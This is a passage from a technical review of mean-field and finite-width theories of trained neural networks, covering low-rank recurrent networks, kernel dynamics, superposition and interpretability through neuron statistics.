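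Redrawing can fail for another reason in networks that are not low-rank. The researchers also tested networks with unrestricted connections, redrawing only the changes that training had made to the weights. These changes are correlated with the random starting weights, and redrawing destroys this correlation along with any populations. Accuracy can therefore fall even when populations are irrelevant to the computation. The redrawn networks worked better when the starting weights were small, as one would expect from this explanation.

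The test does not show that a solution is unique. One network, trained on the two-signal task with different settings, used three populations, and a fourth population contained neurons that played no part in the task. A population also doesn't have to be a separate type of neuron. A mixture of Gaussians can approximate any distribution, so two fitted populations may be parts of a single irregular distribution.

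Unlike the mean-field theories of the earlier sections, this method measures the distribution of neurons in networks that have already learned. Redrawing therefore shows which statistics are enough for a computation, but not why training produces them.

### Higher rank and unrestricted networks

The simplest network that solves a task may use a different mechanism from a larger one. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) studies a rat version of the two-signal task. The rats hear a series of clicks, each from the left or right and at a high or low pitch, and a cue tells them whether to count by location or by pitch.

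Only part of an input has a lasting effect on the decision, namely the part along a certain direction s in the space of neural activity. Write I for the pattern of activity that the input produces. Its influence is then I·s, and the difference between the two contexts splits into two terms:

Δ(I·s) = ΔI·s̄ + Ī·Δs

where Δ is the difference between contexts and a bar is the average over them. In the first term, the cue changes how the network represents the input. In the second, it changes which direction counts. The two mechanisms can produce very similar average activity, so recordings often cannot tell them apart.

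Zhang and colleagues trained many rank-one networks and found that s was the same in both contexts, which other researchers have proved mathematically. These networks can use only the first mechanism, as in the two-population example above. The team then built a rank-three network by hand that uses only the second. Each signal first enters its own collective variable, and the cue determines which of these variables drives the decision. The effective couplings of Beiran and colleagues also describe this network, but a search that stopped at the lowest sufficient rank would not have found it. The lowest rank is therefore a poor guide to what an animal's brain or a network trained without restrictions does.

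Larger trained networks still seem to contain small circuits. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) fits a circuit with a few nodes to the activity of a trained recurrent network. On the colour-and-motion task, the node for each context inhibited the nodes for the other feature, so the irrelevant signal never reached the decision. Earlier researchers had proposed similar hand-designed circuits.

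Ordinary training may also favour low rank even when it isn't imposed. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained networks on several neuroscience tasks and found that low-rank matrices describe the changes gradient descent makes to the connections. The full matrix still has high rank because its starting weights are random. This makes the theory relevant to unrestricted networks, although the changes are correlated with the starting weights, which limits what we can learn by redrawing the weights.

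Different training runs can also end in different solutions. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares 3,400 ordinary recurrent networks on four tasks. Its measure of the distance between two weight matrices ignores how the neurons are numbered, since renumbering them does not change what a network does. Networks with the same training loss can still differ in their connections, dynamics and responses to unfamiliar inputs. Statistics fitted to one network may therefore describe only one of several solutions, and a redrawn network that matches the original on the training task could behave differently on other inputs.

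It is less clear what happens when a network has to track many quantities at once. Recent mathematical work still keeps the rank fixed while the number of neurons goes to infinity, as in the seminar *Concentration of measure in "low-rank" biological neural networks* (2026) at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The number of covariances between the m and n lists grows as the square of the rank. A rank-2 network has four in each population, which 512 neurons can determine quite well, but a rank-100 network has 10,000, far too many to estimate reliably from 512 neurons. A table of that size would also explain little about the computation.

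## Training by gradient descent and networks of finite width

Most theories that predict the distribution of neurons assume that the trained weights are a sample from a posterior and that the network is infinitely wide. In practice, engineers run gradient descent for a limited time on layers with thousands of neurons, so these theories may not describe the networks they build.

### One network, two ways of training

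The linear network solved earlier shows what changes when the weights do not come from a posterior. Its output is the average of a·w over neurons, and it has one training example, with x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose that every weight starts as a draw from a standard Gaussian, and that training is gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise. In suitable units of time, each neuron follows

da/dt = Δw and dw/dt = Δa

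where Δ is the error. The sum a + w therefore grows while the difference a − w shrinks by the same factor. The cloud of neurons stretches along one diagonal and narrows along the other until the covariance of a and w is 1, at which point the output is correct.

| | Gradient descent | Posterior with almost no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of w | 1.414 | 1.618 |
| Variance along the stretched diagonal | 2.414 | 2.618 |
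| Variance along the narrowed diagonal | 0.414 | 0.618 |

In this case, both kinds of training stretch the distribution of the neurons' weights in the same direction and give it the same shape, but the posterior is somewhat wider. Gradient descent without noise never changes a² − w² in any neuron, so the network's trained weights still depend on its starting weights. Langevin noise would remove this dependence.

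### Following one neuron through training

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived mean-field equations for gradient descent itself, in networks with any fixed number of layers. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered magnets. Its fields are histories that cover the whole of training. Each layer has two kernels:

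K(x, t; x′, s) = (1/N) Σ_i φ_i(x, t) φ_i(x′, s)

G(x, t; x′, s) = (1/N) Σ_i g_i(x, t) g_i(x′, s)

Here φ_i(x, t) is the activation of neuron i at training time t, and g_i(x, t) measures how strongly the output responds to a change in that neuron's pre-activation.

The kernels compare two times because the weights accumulate. The current weights are the starting weights plus all the earlier updates, and an update at time s changes w_ij in proportion to g_i(x′, s)φ_j(x′, s). When the network later multiplies this change by the activation φ_j(x, t) and adds up over j, the result contains the lower layer's kernel between times t and s. A neuron's pre-activation is therefore

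h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ ∫ ds Σ [Δ(x′, s) K(x, t; x′, s) + A(x, t; x′, s)] g(x′, s)

The integral runs over all times s before t, and the sum runs over the training inputs x′. The first term, u, comes from the random starting weights and is Gaussian with covariance K. The number γ sets the strength of feature learning. Hidden neurons do not change during training when γ = 0, and the linear example above has γ = 1. A matching equation gives g from the layer above, with G in place of K and a term B in place of A.

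The response terms A and B arise because the same starting weights carry activations up through the network and error signals back down. During training, the lower layer's activations come to depend on signals that have already passed down through those weights. When the activations pass up again, they are no longer independent of the weights, and part of a neuron's own earlier signal returns to it. A measures this feedback as the average change in a lower-layer activation at time t after a small change to its downward signal at time s. Magnets with strong random couplings need a correction for the same reason. A network with one hidden layer has no such feedback.

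Once the fields are known, each neuron draws its own random terms and evolves independently of the others. To find the fields, Bordelon and Pehlevan repeat four steps:

1. Guess the kernels and response terms for every layer.
2. Use the kernels to calculate how the errors change during training.
3. Draw several random neurons for each layer and follow each through the whole of training.
4. Average over these neurons to get new kernels and response terms, and blend them with the old ones.

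This is the same guess-and-check procedure used for the magnet, but each guess is a whole history instead of one number. About 15 rounds were enough for a network with three hidden layers.

### How well the predictions match

In the main test, networks with three hidden layers learned ten images from CIFAR-10. At a width of 2,500, the theory reproduced the loss curves, the kernels, and the distribution of pre-activations before and after training. Bordelon and Pehlevan also compared predicted and measured kernels at several widths using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two kernels match up to scale. Agreement was nearly perfect at widths of about 500 and above. In narrower networks, the errors in K were largest in the last layers and the errors in G in the first, because random deviations build up in the direction each signal travels.

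In tests on linear networks with five hidden layers, a simpler approximation that left out the response terms worked when feature learning was weak but underestimated the change in the kernels when it was strong. Another, which added a small correction to a frozen network, also failed when feature learning was strong.

The two-layer example shows why such corrections fail. After training, the variance of w is √(1 + γ²), and adding the first correction to the frozen value of 1 gives 1 + γ²/2. At γ = 1 this is 1.5 instead of 1.414, a tolerable error. At γ = 3 it is 5.5 instead of 3.16, and including the next term, −γ⁴/8, gives −4.6, but a variance cannot be negative.

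Solving the full theory takes a lot of computation. With P examples and T time steps, each kernel is a matrix with PT rows, and the computing time grows as (PT)³. Ten images and 100 steps need 1,000 rows, but 50,000 images and 10,000 steps would need 500 million. Other researchers have computed the training of an infinitely wide network on all of CIFAR-10, but only for a modified form of gradient descent. For more realistic networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan instead tested a consequence of the theory. They trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on two classes of CIFAR-10 at the same γ, and the loss curves were nearly the same.

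The equations also extend to momentum, weight decay and finite step sizes. Conditional independence therefore does not require a posterior, which resolves the first objection in principle. But the derivation is not fully rigorous, and it assumes that the number of examples and the length of training stay fixed as the width grows.

### Why two neurons are almost independent

In the mean-field scaling, one neuron supplies about 1/N of the output. It can shift the error by only about that much, so its effect on the distribution of any other neuron is equally small. The covariance between two given neurons, taken over trained networks, therefore vanishes at infinite width and is of order 1/N in a finite network. (Over inputs, two neurons in the same network can be strongly correlated at any width.)

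The size of the covariance is easy to calculate for the linear network under the posterior with κ = 1. Each neuron's contribution a·w has a variance of 1.863 over networks. If the neurons were independent, the output would have a variance of 1.863/N. The fit to the data multiplies this distribution by a second Gaussian, with variance 1/N, and for a product of Gaussians the inverse variances add up:

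1/Var(f) = N/1.863 + N, so Var(f) = 0.651/N

The output is the average of N contributions, so its variance is also (1.863 + (N − 1)C)/N, where C is the covariance between any two contributions. Setting the two expressions equal gives C ≈ −1.21/N. The covariance is negative because a neuron that contributes too much reduces the error that drives the others.

With 10,000 neurons, C is about −0.00012, far too small to notice in any one pair. But there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and their combined effect removes 65% of the variance that independent neurons would produce, reducing the spread of the output between networks from 0.014 to 0.008. Treating neurons as independent therefore gives the right average output but overestimates how much the output varies between training runs.

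### The finite-width theory and its limits

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, worked out these corrections for gradient descent. Over random starting weights, the kernels and errors have a nearly Gaussian distribution around their infinite-width values, with a covariance of order 1/N. This covariance depends on how much each kernel would vary if the neurons were independent, and on how strongly the fields respond to changes in one another. In the linear example, independent neurons would give the variance of 1.863/N, and the fields' responses to one another reduce it to 0.651/N.

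The variances measured across 1,000 two-layer networks of 256 neurons, each trained on a single example, matched the theory quite accurately. In networks of different widths N, the squared deviations from the infinite-width values shrank as 1/N. Stronger feature learning reduced the variation in predictions on a new input. In deeper linear networks, it also reduced the variation in the final kernels relative to their size, although the training error could vary more during training. A network that learns features strongly can therefore be closer to its infinite-width limit than one that hardly learns them.

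The number of examples is a more serious problem. In a two-layer linear network trained on P unrelated examples, the variance of the training error grows as P/N, and the first correction stops being accurate once P is comparable to N. Real datasets usually contain far more examples than a layer has neurons, although real examples are related to one another.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. Narrow networks learned more slowly, even after the outputs of all eight were averaged. The slowdown was proportional to 1/N for wide networks, but a further correction became noticeable below about 100 channels.

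### Different widths on real tasks

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, asked how wide a network must be before making it wider stops changing its behaviour. They used the maximal update parameterisation, which extends the mean-field scaling to transformers and other architectures. The widths they needed are within the range that engineers use:

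| Task | Length of training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | one pass | 4,000 |

At large widths, networks of different widths had nearly the same loss, predictions for individual inputs, and kernels. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m networks, the distribution of pre-activations was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, but its new shape was almost the same at every width. In transformers trained on Wikitext-103, the distribution stayed close to Gaussian, although its mean and variance changed. Realistic networks can therefore have a single-neuron distribution that hardly depends on width, as mean-field theory predicts.

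On the harder tasks, ImageNet and text, narrow networks eventually fell behind wide ones, and the narrower the network, the earlier this happened. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the random differences between them, but a single wide network still did better, so most of the gap was a systematic effect of width. Late in training, the loss followed CN^(−β) + D, where β depended on the task and differed clearly from 1. An expansion around infinite width predicts β = 1 for every task, so this finite-width theory fails late in training on the tasks that most resemble practical ones.

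Part of the explanation may be the neural tangent kernel, which determines how fast the network learns each part of the target. In the networks Vyas and colleagues examined, the kernel's eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay in directions that the network learns slowly.

Repeated passes through a small dataset also broke the agreement. Training losses still differed at the largest widths tested, and when half the labels were wrong, some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wide ones.

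The study compares networks only with one another, using the widest to approximate the infinite limit, and not with a solution of the mean-field equations. Vyas and colleagues caution that their result holds for a fixed length of training, whereas companies usually train larger models on more data.

A narrow and a wide network with matching losses can also represent a feature in different layers, as happened when specialised neurons shifted between layers in Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel's small networks.

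### What a theory of pairs could add

A theory of pairs of neurons could detect coordination that the distribution of a single neuron does not show. The modular addition network of 512 neurons has about 47 neurons for each of its 11 frequencies, and the algorithm works by having their phases cancel unwanted waves. Independent random phases would typically leave such a wave at about 15% of its strength, while evenly spaced phases would cancel it completely. The phase of a single neuron is uniform in both cases, so only the relation between neurons differs. The average cosine of the difference between two phases is 0 for independent neurons and −1/46 for evenly spaced ones. A very weak relation between pairs can therefore make a large difference to the computation.

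Such a theory might also describe the competition between specialised neurons that plain mean-field theory leaves out.

In July 2026, PIRAMID announced that it is developing a mean-field model of this kind. Its basic variables would include covariances between neurons and a measure of how localised a representation is. The team hopes to explain why some models learn robust, reusable features while others remain brittle. The model is unpublished, and the announcement gives no equations or results for it.

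PIRAMID slightly overstates the contrast between the model and theories, including Bordelon and Pehlevan's, that treat feature learning through the predictor or through kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations also give the full distribution of a single neuron, and their finite-width theory gives the covariances of the fields. However, their infinite-width theory has no direct interaction between particular neurons.

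The announcement also does not specify whether the covariances are taken over inputs or over trained networks. Covariances over inputs can be large, and a researcher can measure them in one network. Covariances over networks are of order 1/N in the ordinary wide limit. They would matter more only if a model had several competing solutions, a few specialised neurons or perhaps noise from superposition.

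### The dispute over wide limits

In April 2026, these results became part of an argument about whether deep learning theory explains real networks. Simon and colleagues had proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that predicts coarse statistics of training, and they cited wide limits as part of the evidence that such a theory is emerging. They want to make explicit where the theory fails, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed networks.

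LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong, was sceptical of learning mechanics, objecting that it covers important aspects of deep learning but is less a theory of the whole. *Quick Paper Review* (2026) also describes widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among academics and the people who build AI systems.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another post by LawrenceC, discusses a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that ordinary networks can fit randomly assigned labels. Classical theory had tried to explain good performance on new data by limits on what a network can fit, but networks that can memorise random labels are not limited in this way. LawrenceC admitted that "killed" was an exaggeration.

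A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, apparently Vaintrob, defends mean-field theory and likens the relation between it and the frozen limit to that between classical and quantum mechanics. The commenter argues that corrections to a frozen network keep most of its poor generalisation because they always start from the same trivial solution. Mean-field theory starts from a solution in which the neurons have already changed. The failed expansion of √(1 + γ²) supports the point about starting from the wrong solution, but it is not evidence about generalisation.

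LawrenceC then became "(slightly) more positive", at least about mean-field work. The critic had associated wide limits mainly with frozen networks. The maximal update parameterisation lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a large one. LawrenceC had thought of it as largely one person's achievement, but now saw it as the product of a longer research tradition. LawrenceC still thought it far from established that theory can explain why training generalises, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns, and did not think that mean-field work had solved the puzzle raised by Zhang and colleagues.

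In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, real networks behaved much like wider ones for a substantial part of training, so wide limits are hard to dismiss as irrelevant. But this similarity does not explain what the networks learn. The strongest criticism seems to come from a reader of *Quick Paper Review*, who argued that theory is already impressive and that its trouble connecting with the most advanced language models shows the need for more theory about data. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations for fully connected networks, the training data appear only as a list of correct answers and a table of inner products between inputs. Even a complete solution of these equations for a large collection of text would not identify which regularities of language had shaped the neurons.

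## Networks that hold more features than they have neurons

Mean-field theory averages over many neurons that play the same role, but in superposition there may be no such group. Suppose 50 neurons represent 100 features and each neuron responds to 11 of them. There are about 140 trillion ways to choose 11 features out of 100, so two neurons will almost never respond to the same set.

The theory can still work if it averages over something more numerous than neurons. A layer with 1,024 neurons and 3,072 features has about 3.1 million neuron-feature pairs, each with its own weights. Vaintrob's model of superposition describes the distribution of these weights instead of that of whole neurons.

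### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space with N dimensions can hold only N directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold a huge number that are nearly at right angles. The overlap of two directions is the inner product of their unit vectors, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions are the same. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.03, positive or negative. The largest overlap is about 0.16 among 3,072 random directions and only about 0.22 among a million.

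Overlaps cause interference. When one feature is active, a neuron that reads along another feature's direction receives the overlap between the two. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, start from a classical lower bound on the largest overlap among F directions in N dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √( (F − N) / (N(F − 1)) )

For 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, this overlap is 0.026. Even if every overlap is this small, interference adds up when several features are active, typically to about 0.04 with two active features and 0.26 with 100.

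Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that subtracts a small threshold from each reading and then applies a ReLU. If the directions are well spread, the readout identifies the active features in almost every combination of up to about N/log F of them. It is guaranteed to work for every combination only up to about √N active features. With 1,024 neurons and 3,072 features, these limits are about 130 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

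### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that receives m on-off features and computes the AND of every pair, which is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron with pre-activation x_1 + x_2 − 1 computes the AND of one pair, so with a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

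Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and keeps the −1. Each neuron is then active whenever at least two features in its subset are active. One can read off the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging all the neurons that connect to both.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to each feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons connect to both feature 1 and feature 2. If only these two features are active, all 25 neurons have an activation of 1, so their average is 1, which is correct. If features 1 and 7 are active instead, only the neurons among the 25 that also connect to feature 7 are active. About one in twenty do, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. The same 10,000 neurons can therefore compute most of the half-million ANDs with small errors, as long as few features are active at once.

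This is encouraging for mean-field theory because the neurons are independent draws from one distribution and each output is an average over neurons. Having more features than neurons does not by itself rule out a mean-field description.

Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows only about as fast as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition, and even more slowly, as a power of log m, if every feature has its own input. These results describe very large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that for a million features the logarithmic factor in the second case is already about 25 billion. Using one neuron for each pair of features would take 500 billion neurons.

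In a deep network, interference from one layer would grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers that clean up the features. This lets a network of width N imitate a sparse circuit of width about N^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. They cite weak evidence that language models do something similar. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, small changes to the activations often hardly affect the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that error correction must treat the directions of features differently from all other directions.

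They also prove that a sufficiently wide random network makes the AND of every pair of features readable without any training. Being able to read a feature from a layer therefore does not show that the network uses it.

### A limit on computation

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to give a lower bound on the information in a network's weights. Suppose one architecture must be able to produce 1,000 given outputs in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000! possible orders, and specifying one takes at least 8,529 bits, so the weights must contain at least that much information. For M outputs, the requirement grows as M log M.

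A layer of N neurons that takes input from another layer of N neurons has N² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, the network can compute at most about N²/log N features. For 1,024 neurons, this is roughly 100,000, ignoring constants. A layer could represent exponentially many features if it didn't have to compute them.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. These networks compute M pairwise ANDs exactly with about √M·log M neurons, provided that at most two inputs are active. The number of neurons needed rises exponentially with the number of active inputs.

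The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs in any order. It does not limit a network built for one function, so Hänni and colleagues' network for the fixed list of all pairs can need fewer neurons. Even so, the number of weights seems a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a network can compute in superposition.

### A network trained to remove noise

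Hänni and colleagues chose the weights of their error-correction layers by hand. In January 2026, Vaintrob published an informal write-up of experiments on what a network learns when trained on a similar task. He developed part of the theory with Zohar Ringel and ran the experiments with Lucas Teixeira of Principles of Intelligence.

The input is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added. The network must output the list without the noise. It has one hidden layer and no biases. In the main experiment, the hidden layer has 1,024 neurons for 3,072 features. Each neuron has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every feature.

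The nonlinearity is tanh(z)³. It is nearly flat around zero, so it suppresses small disturbances much more than real signals. A pre-activation of 0.1 gives an activation of 0.001, and one of 1.5 gives 0.74. The function is also odd and bounded, which simplifies the theory.

Vaintrob rebalanced the loss because, under the ordinary squared error, a network that always outputs 0 would score better than one that reads each feature along its own direction. When two features are active, 3,070 of the 3,072 correct outputs are 0, so always outputting 0 gives a total squared error of 2. Reading each feature along its own direction finds both active features but adds interference to all the other outputs, which makes the total squared error about 4 even with the best possible directions.

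He compared this network with one that had more neurons than features but the same total number of weights. He trained both on effectively unlimited data. He then plotted each neuron-feature pair as a point, with its encoder weight on one axis and its decoder weight on the other.

Without superposition, the weights took five values, apart from tiny numerical errors. Each neuron handled at most one feature, and features with the same number of neurons had weights of the same size. For example, if some features had two neurons and others had three, the nonzero weights would have two sizes, each positive or negative. The fifth value would be zero, for neurons and features with no connection.

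With superposition, the points formed similar clusters, with encoder weights near −1.5, 0 or 1.5. But within each cluster the weights were scattered, apparently at random.

### Frustration

Vaintrob explains the scatter with an idea from the physics of magnets. Suppose there are three spins, and each pair has lower energy when its two spins disagree. If the first spin points up and the second points down, the third must agree with one of them, so the three pairs can't all disagree. Six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. Physicists call this conflict frustration. Four spins around a square are not frustrated, because they can alternate between up and down. On a large triangular grid, the number of tied arrangements grows exponentially with the number of spins, and most of them look disordered.

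Similarly, each feature in the denoising network needs several neurons to carry its signal, but the loss is lower when any two features share few neurons. With three times as many features as neurons, no arrangement can satisfy both requirements for every feature. Vaintrob's simplified theory predicts that a random arrangement is nearly optimal. In this arrangement, each neuron connects to each feature independently with some probability p, and all of a neuron's connections have the same sign, chosen at random.

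The conflict is mainly over which features share a neuron. The signs matter less than this description suggests. Because tanh³ is odd, flipping the sign of all of one neuron's encoder and decoder weights leaves the output unchanged.

Once the pattern of connections is fixed, training adjusts the weights to suit it. Suppose p = 0.05, so each feature has about 51 neurons. Two features share 2.6 neurons on average, but some pairs share none and others share six or more. Each neuron serves about 154 features, and each weight has to compensate for a different combination of overlaps. If many small, nearly independent adjustments add up, their total is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

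This scatter comes from the irregular pattern of connections, not from the choice of examples, so more data would not remove it. It also differs from the random fluctuations in Langevin training. Vaintrob reports that each pattern usually has a single best set of weights nearby, so training again from the same pattern should reproduce the scatter exactly.

### How well the prediction fits

The mean-field theory predicts where the clusters lie and how common each one is. It also predicts that the scatter within each cluster becomes Gaussian in a suitable limit of large networks. Vaintrob reports good agreement but gives neither the equations nor a numerical measure of the fit. In the plot, the central cluster looks roughly Gaussian, but the outer clusters do not and may each contain two kinds of points. He suspects that the theory misses some hidden order and that the network is too small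 for the limit to apply well.

The agreement also depends on conditions chosen to suit the theory. Vaintrob trained another network with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and a standard classification loss. Its weights still formed clusters, but points in different clusters were correlated, so a theory of independent points was no longer enough. A network with 768 features and 512 neurons developed regular structure that he could not explain.

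Vaintrob hoped to write a formal paper in 2026, but he still described the complete analysis as unpublished in a later post. The experiments are good evidence that superposition can blur the weights of a trained network, but so far there is little public evidence that the theory predicts the details.

### A second network with scattered weights

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found similar clusters on a different task. Their network receives 100 numbers, about two of them non-zero at a time, and must output the ReLU of each using only 50 ReLU neurons. An earlier network seemed to succeed at a version of this task, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, its advantage disappeared when researchers removed an unintended mixing of the features from the target.

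When trained on the squared error, the new network computed half the outputs perfectly and did not compute the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, and it computed all 100 outputs about equally well. In both studies, the network used superposition only after the researchers changed the ordinary squared error.

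The encoder weights formed two clusters, one at 0.34 with a spread of 0.06 and the other at −0.02 with a spread of 0.01. Each feature had large weights to between five and seven neurons. Neurons that served more features had smaller weights, which accounts for some of the spread. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a pattern in which every neuron served the same number of features, the best weights varied almost as much. Frustration would explain this, although they do not fully understand what determines the individual values.

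They also replaced the trained weights with a simple description that uses one value for each connection, another for each missing connection, and a third for the scale of the decoder. The loss then depended on the pattern of connections:

| Pattern of connections | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random, five neurons per feature | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
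| Equal load on every neuron | 1.67 |
| Equal load, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own pattern | 1.13 |

A random pattern is therefore far from optimal in this network. The trained pattern is also more regular than a pattern of independent connections. With independent connections and an average of 5.5 neurons per feature, that number would typically vary by about 2, so some features would have only one or two neurons. In the trained network, every feature had at least five.

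These results show that a theory treating connections as independent can miss structure that substantially lowers the loss, just as it would miss the evenly spaced phases in modular addition. They do not refute Vaintrob's prediction, which concerns much larger networks and a different loss. The fourth power is especially sensitive to the worst overlaps, and random differences between features should matter less when each has many neurons.

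### Circuits that regularise each other

Vaintrob makes a broader conjecture about networks that contain many circuits. Under the standard scaling, a single simple circuit in a very wide network would leave the neurons close to their prior. But many circuits have to share the same neurons and limited weight sizes, and he expects this to regularise each circuit so strongly that it behaves as if it were alone in a network under the mean-field scaling. The single-circuit theory from earlier sections could then describe small parts of a large network.

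The output scales show how this might happen. Suppose 100 circuits divide 10,000 neurons equally, so each has 100. The standard scaling multiplies the output by 1/√10,000, or 1/100. For a separate network of 100 neurons, the mean-field scale would be 1/100 and the standard scale 1/10. Each circuit therefore has the mean-field output scale even though the whole network has the standard one. The match is exact only because the number of circuits equals the number of neurons in each. Under Langevin training, the noise would also have to be lower than in the standard scaling.

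When circuits share neurons instead of dividing them up, their effects on each neuron can add up. Under the standard scaling, fitting one output changes the log-probability of a neuron's incoming weights by order 1/N. With M outputs, the total can be of order M/N, which is 3 for 3,072 outputs and 1,024 neurons. The neurons then need not stay frozen, but each neuron's effect on itself, which the mean-field derivation ignores, adds up in the same way. This may be one reason Vaintrob expects a full theory of the denoising network to combine mean-field and Gaussian-process behaviour.

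The conjecture requires a link between the circuits. Weight decay penalises each weight separately, so circuits that use different neurons and do not compete for them would not regularise each other. Interference could provide the link. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, every active output was about 81% of its correct size. They attribute this to the other features, because a smaller signal interferes less with those features' outputs. This resembles mutual regularisation, but it does not test whether each feature follows the mean-field law.

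Vaintrob says the idea can be worked out fully in the denoising model, but until he publishes that analysis, the conjecture has little direct support. It is also hard to refute in general, because he deliberately leaves the notion of a shared resource vague and expects some circuits to follow the standard limit instead.

Researchers could test a specific version of this conjecture by training a wide network under the standard scaling on one simple task, then adding more and more unrelated tasks. The neurons' weights for the first task should start close to the prior and, as tasks are added, approach the mean-field prediction for that task alone, with the regularisation strength as the only fitted parameter. The conjecture would fail if those weights stayed close to the prior, or if no single regularisation strength could reproduce their distribution. It would also be doubtful if the result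 depended on which tasks the researchers added, even when those tasks took up the same share of the network.

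## Using neuron statistics to find features and circuits

A large network may contain many small circuits, but mean-field theory does not yet provide a method for finding them. The case for building such a method out of neuron statistics has four premises:

1. The statistics of the neurons in each layer determine what the network computes.
2. Only a few directions in those statistics matter for the computation.
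3. Those directions are the network's features.
4. The way each layer's features depend on the features of the layer below is the circuit.

PIRAMID's plans rely on roughly this argument. Each premise holds in some small networks, and each can also fail.

### Whose statistics to measure

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments on recurrent networks. Researchers redrew the networks' weights at random, and the right covariances were often enough to restore the computation. Deeper networks need more care because their mean-field equations can have several self-consistent solutions. Vaintrob and Hänni state the equations for one solution at a time, whereas averaging over training runs mixes the solutions.

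The network that multiplies four inputs by first pairing them shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a third of all training runs settle on each of the three pairings. Averaged over runs, the kernel of the first layer is

K(x, x′) = ¼ + (1/24) Σ x_i x_j x_i′ x_j′

where the sum runs over all six pairs of inputs. Every pair has the same strength, as it would in an untrained layer, even though each individual network strongly prefers two of them. To explain a particular network, we therefore have to measure its own statistics.

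### Variance and relevance

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) support the second premise in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* by pointing to gaps in the eigenvalues of kernels and to directions in which activations hardly vary. They take both as signs that a network treats many directions as small, irrelevant fluctuations, but they think these patterns probably reflect only part of the structure in the data.

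A direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. For example, a feature that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001, but if the output multiplies it by 100, it contributes about 10 to the output's variance. A fluctuation with a variance of 0.1 contributes only 0.001 if the output multiplies it by 0.1. Ranking the two by variance would put the one with the smaller effect first, so a method for finding features also has to measure how strongly the output responds to each direction.

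There may also be more relevant directions than neurons. The denoising network in the previous section represents 3,072 features with 1,024 neurons, but the covariance matrix of those neurons has only 1,024 eigenvectors, so at least 2,048 features would have no eigenvector of their own.

### Choosing the axes

Even if we know which subspace of a layer's activations matters, we still have to find which directions in it are the features. Covariances don't determine these directions when the features are equally strong, because rotating the features within the subspace leaves the covariances unchanged. In a 100-dimensional subspace, this leaves 4,950 angles undetermined.

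Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, uses the marginals to determine these angles. It first transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then looks for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible. In practice this usually means making their marginals as non-Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent signals tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves.

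Take two independent features x_1 and x_2, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look along a direction at angle θ:

z = x_1 cos θ + x_2 sin θ

The variance of z is 1 at every angle. Its fourth-order cumulant is

⟨z⁴⟩ − 3 = −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is −2 along either feature and −1 halfway between them, so it is furthest from zero along the features. If x_1 and x_2 were Gaussian, it would be zero at every angle, and no other statistic of the activations could identify the features' directions either. In general, the method can recover independent features as long as at most one of them is Gaussian and the layer has at least as many dimensions as features.

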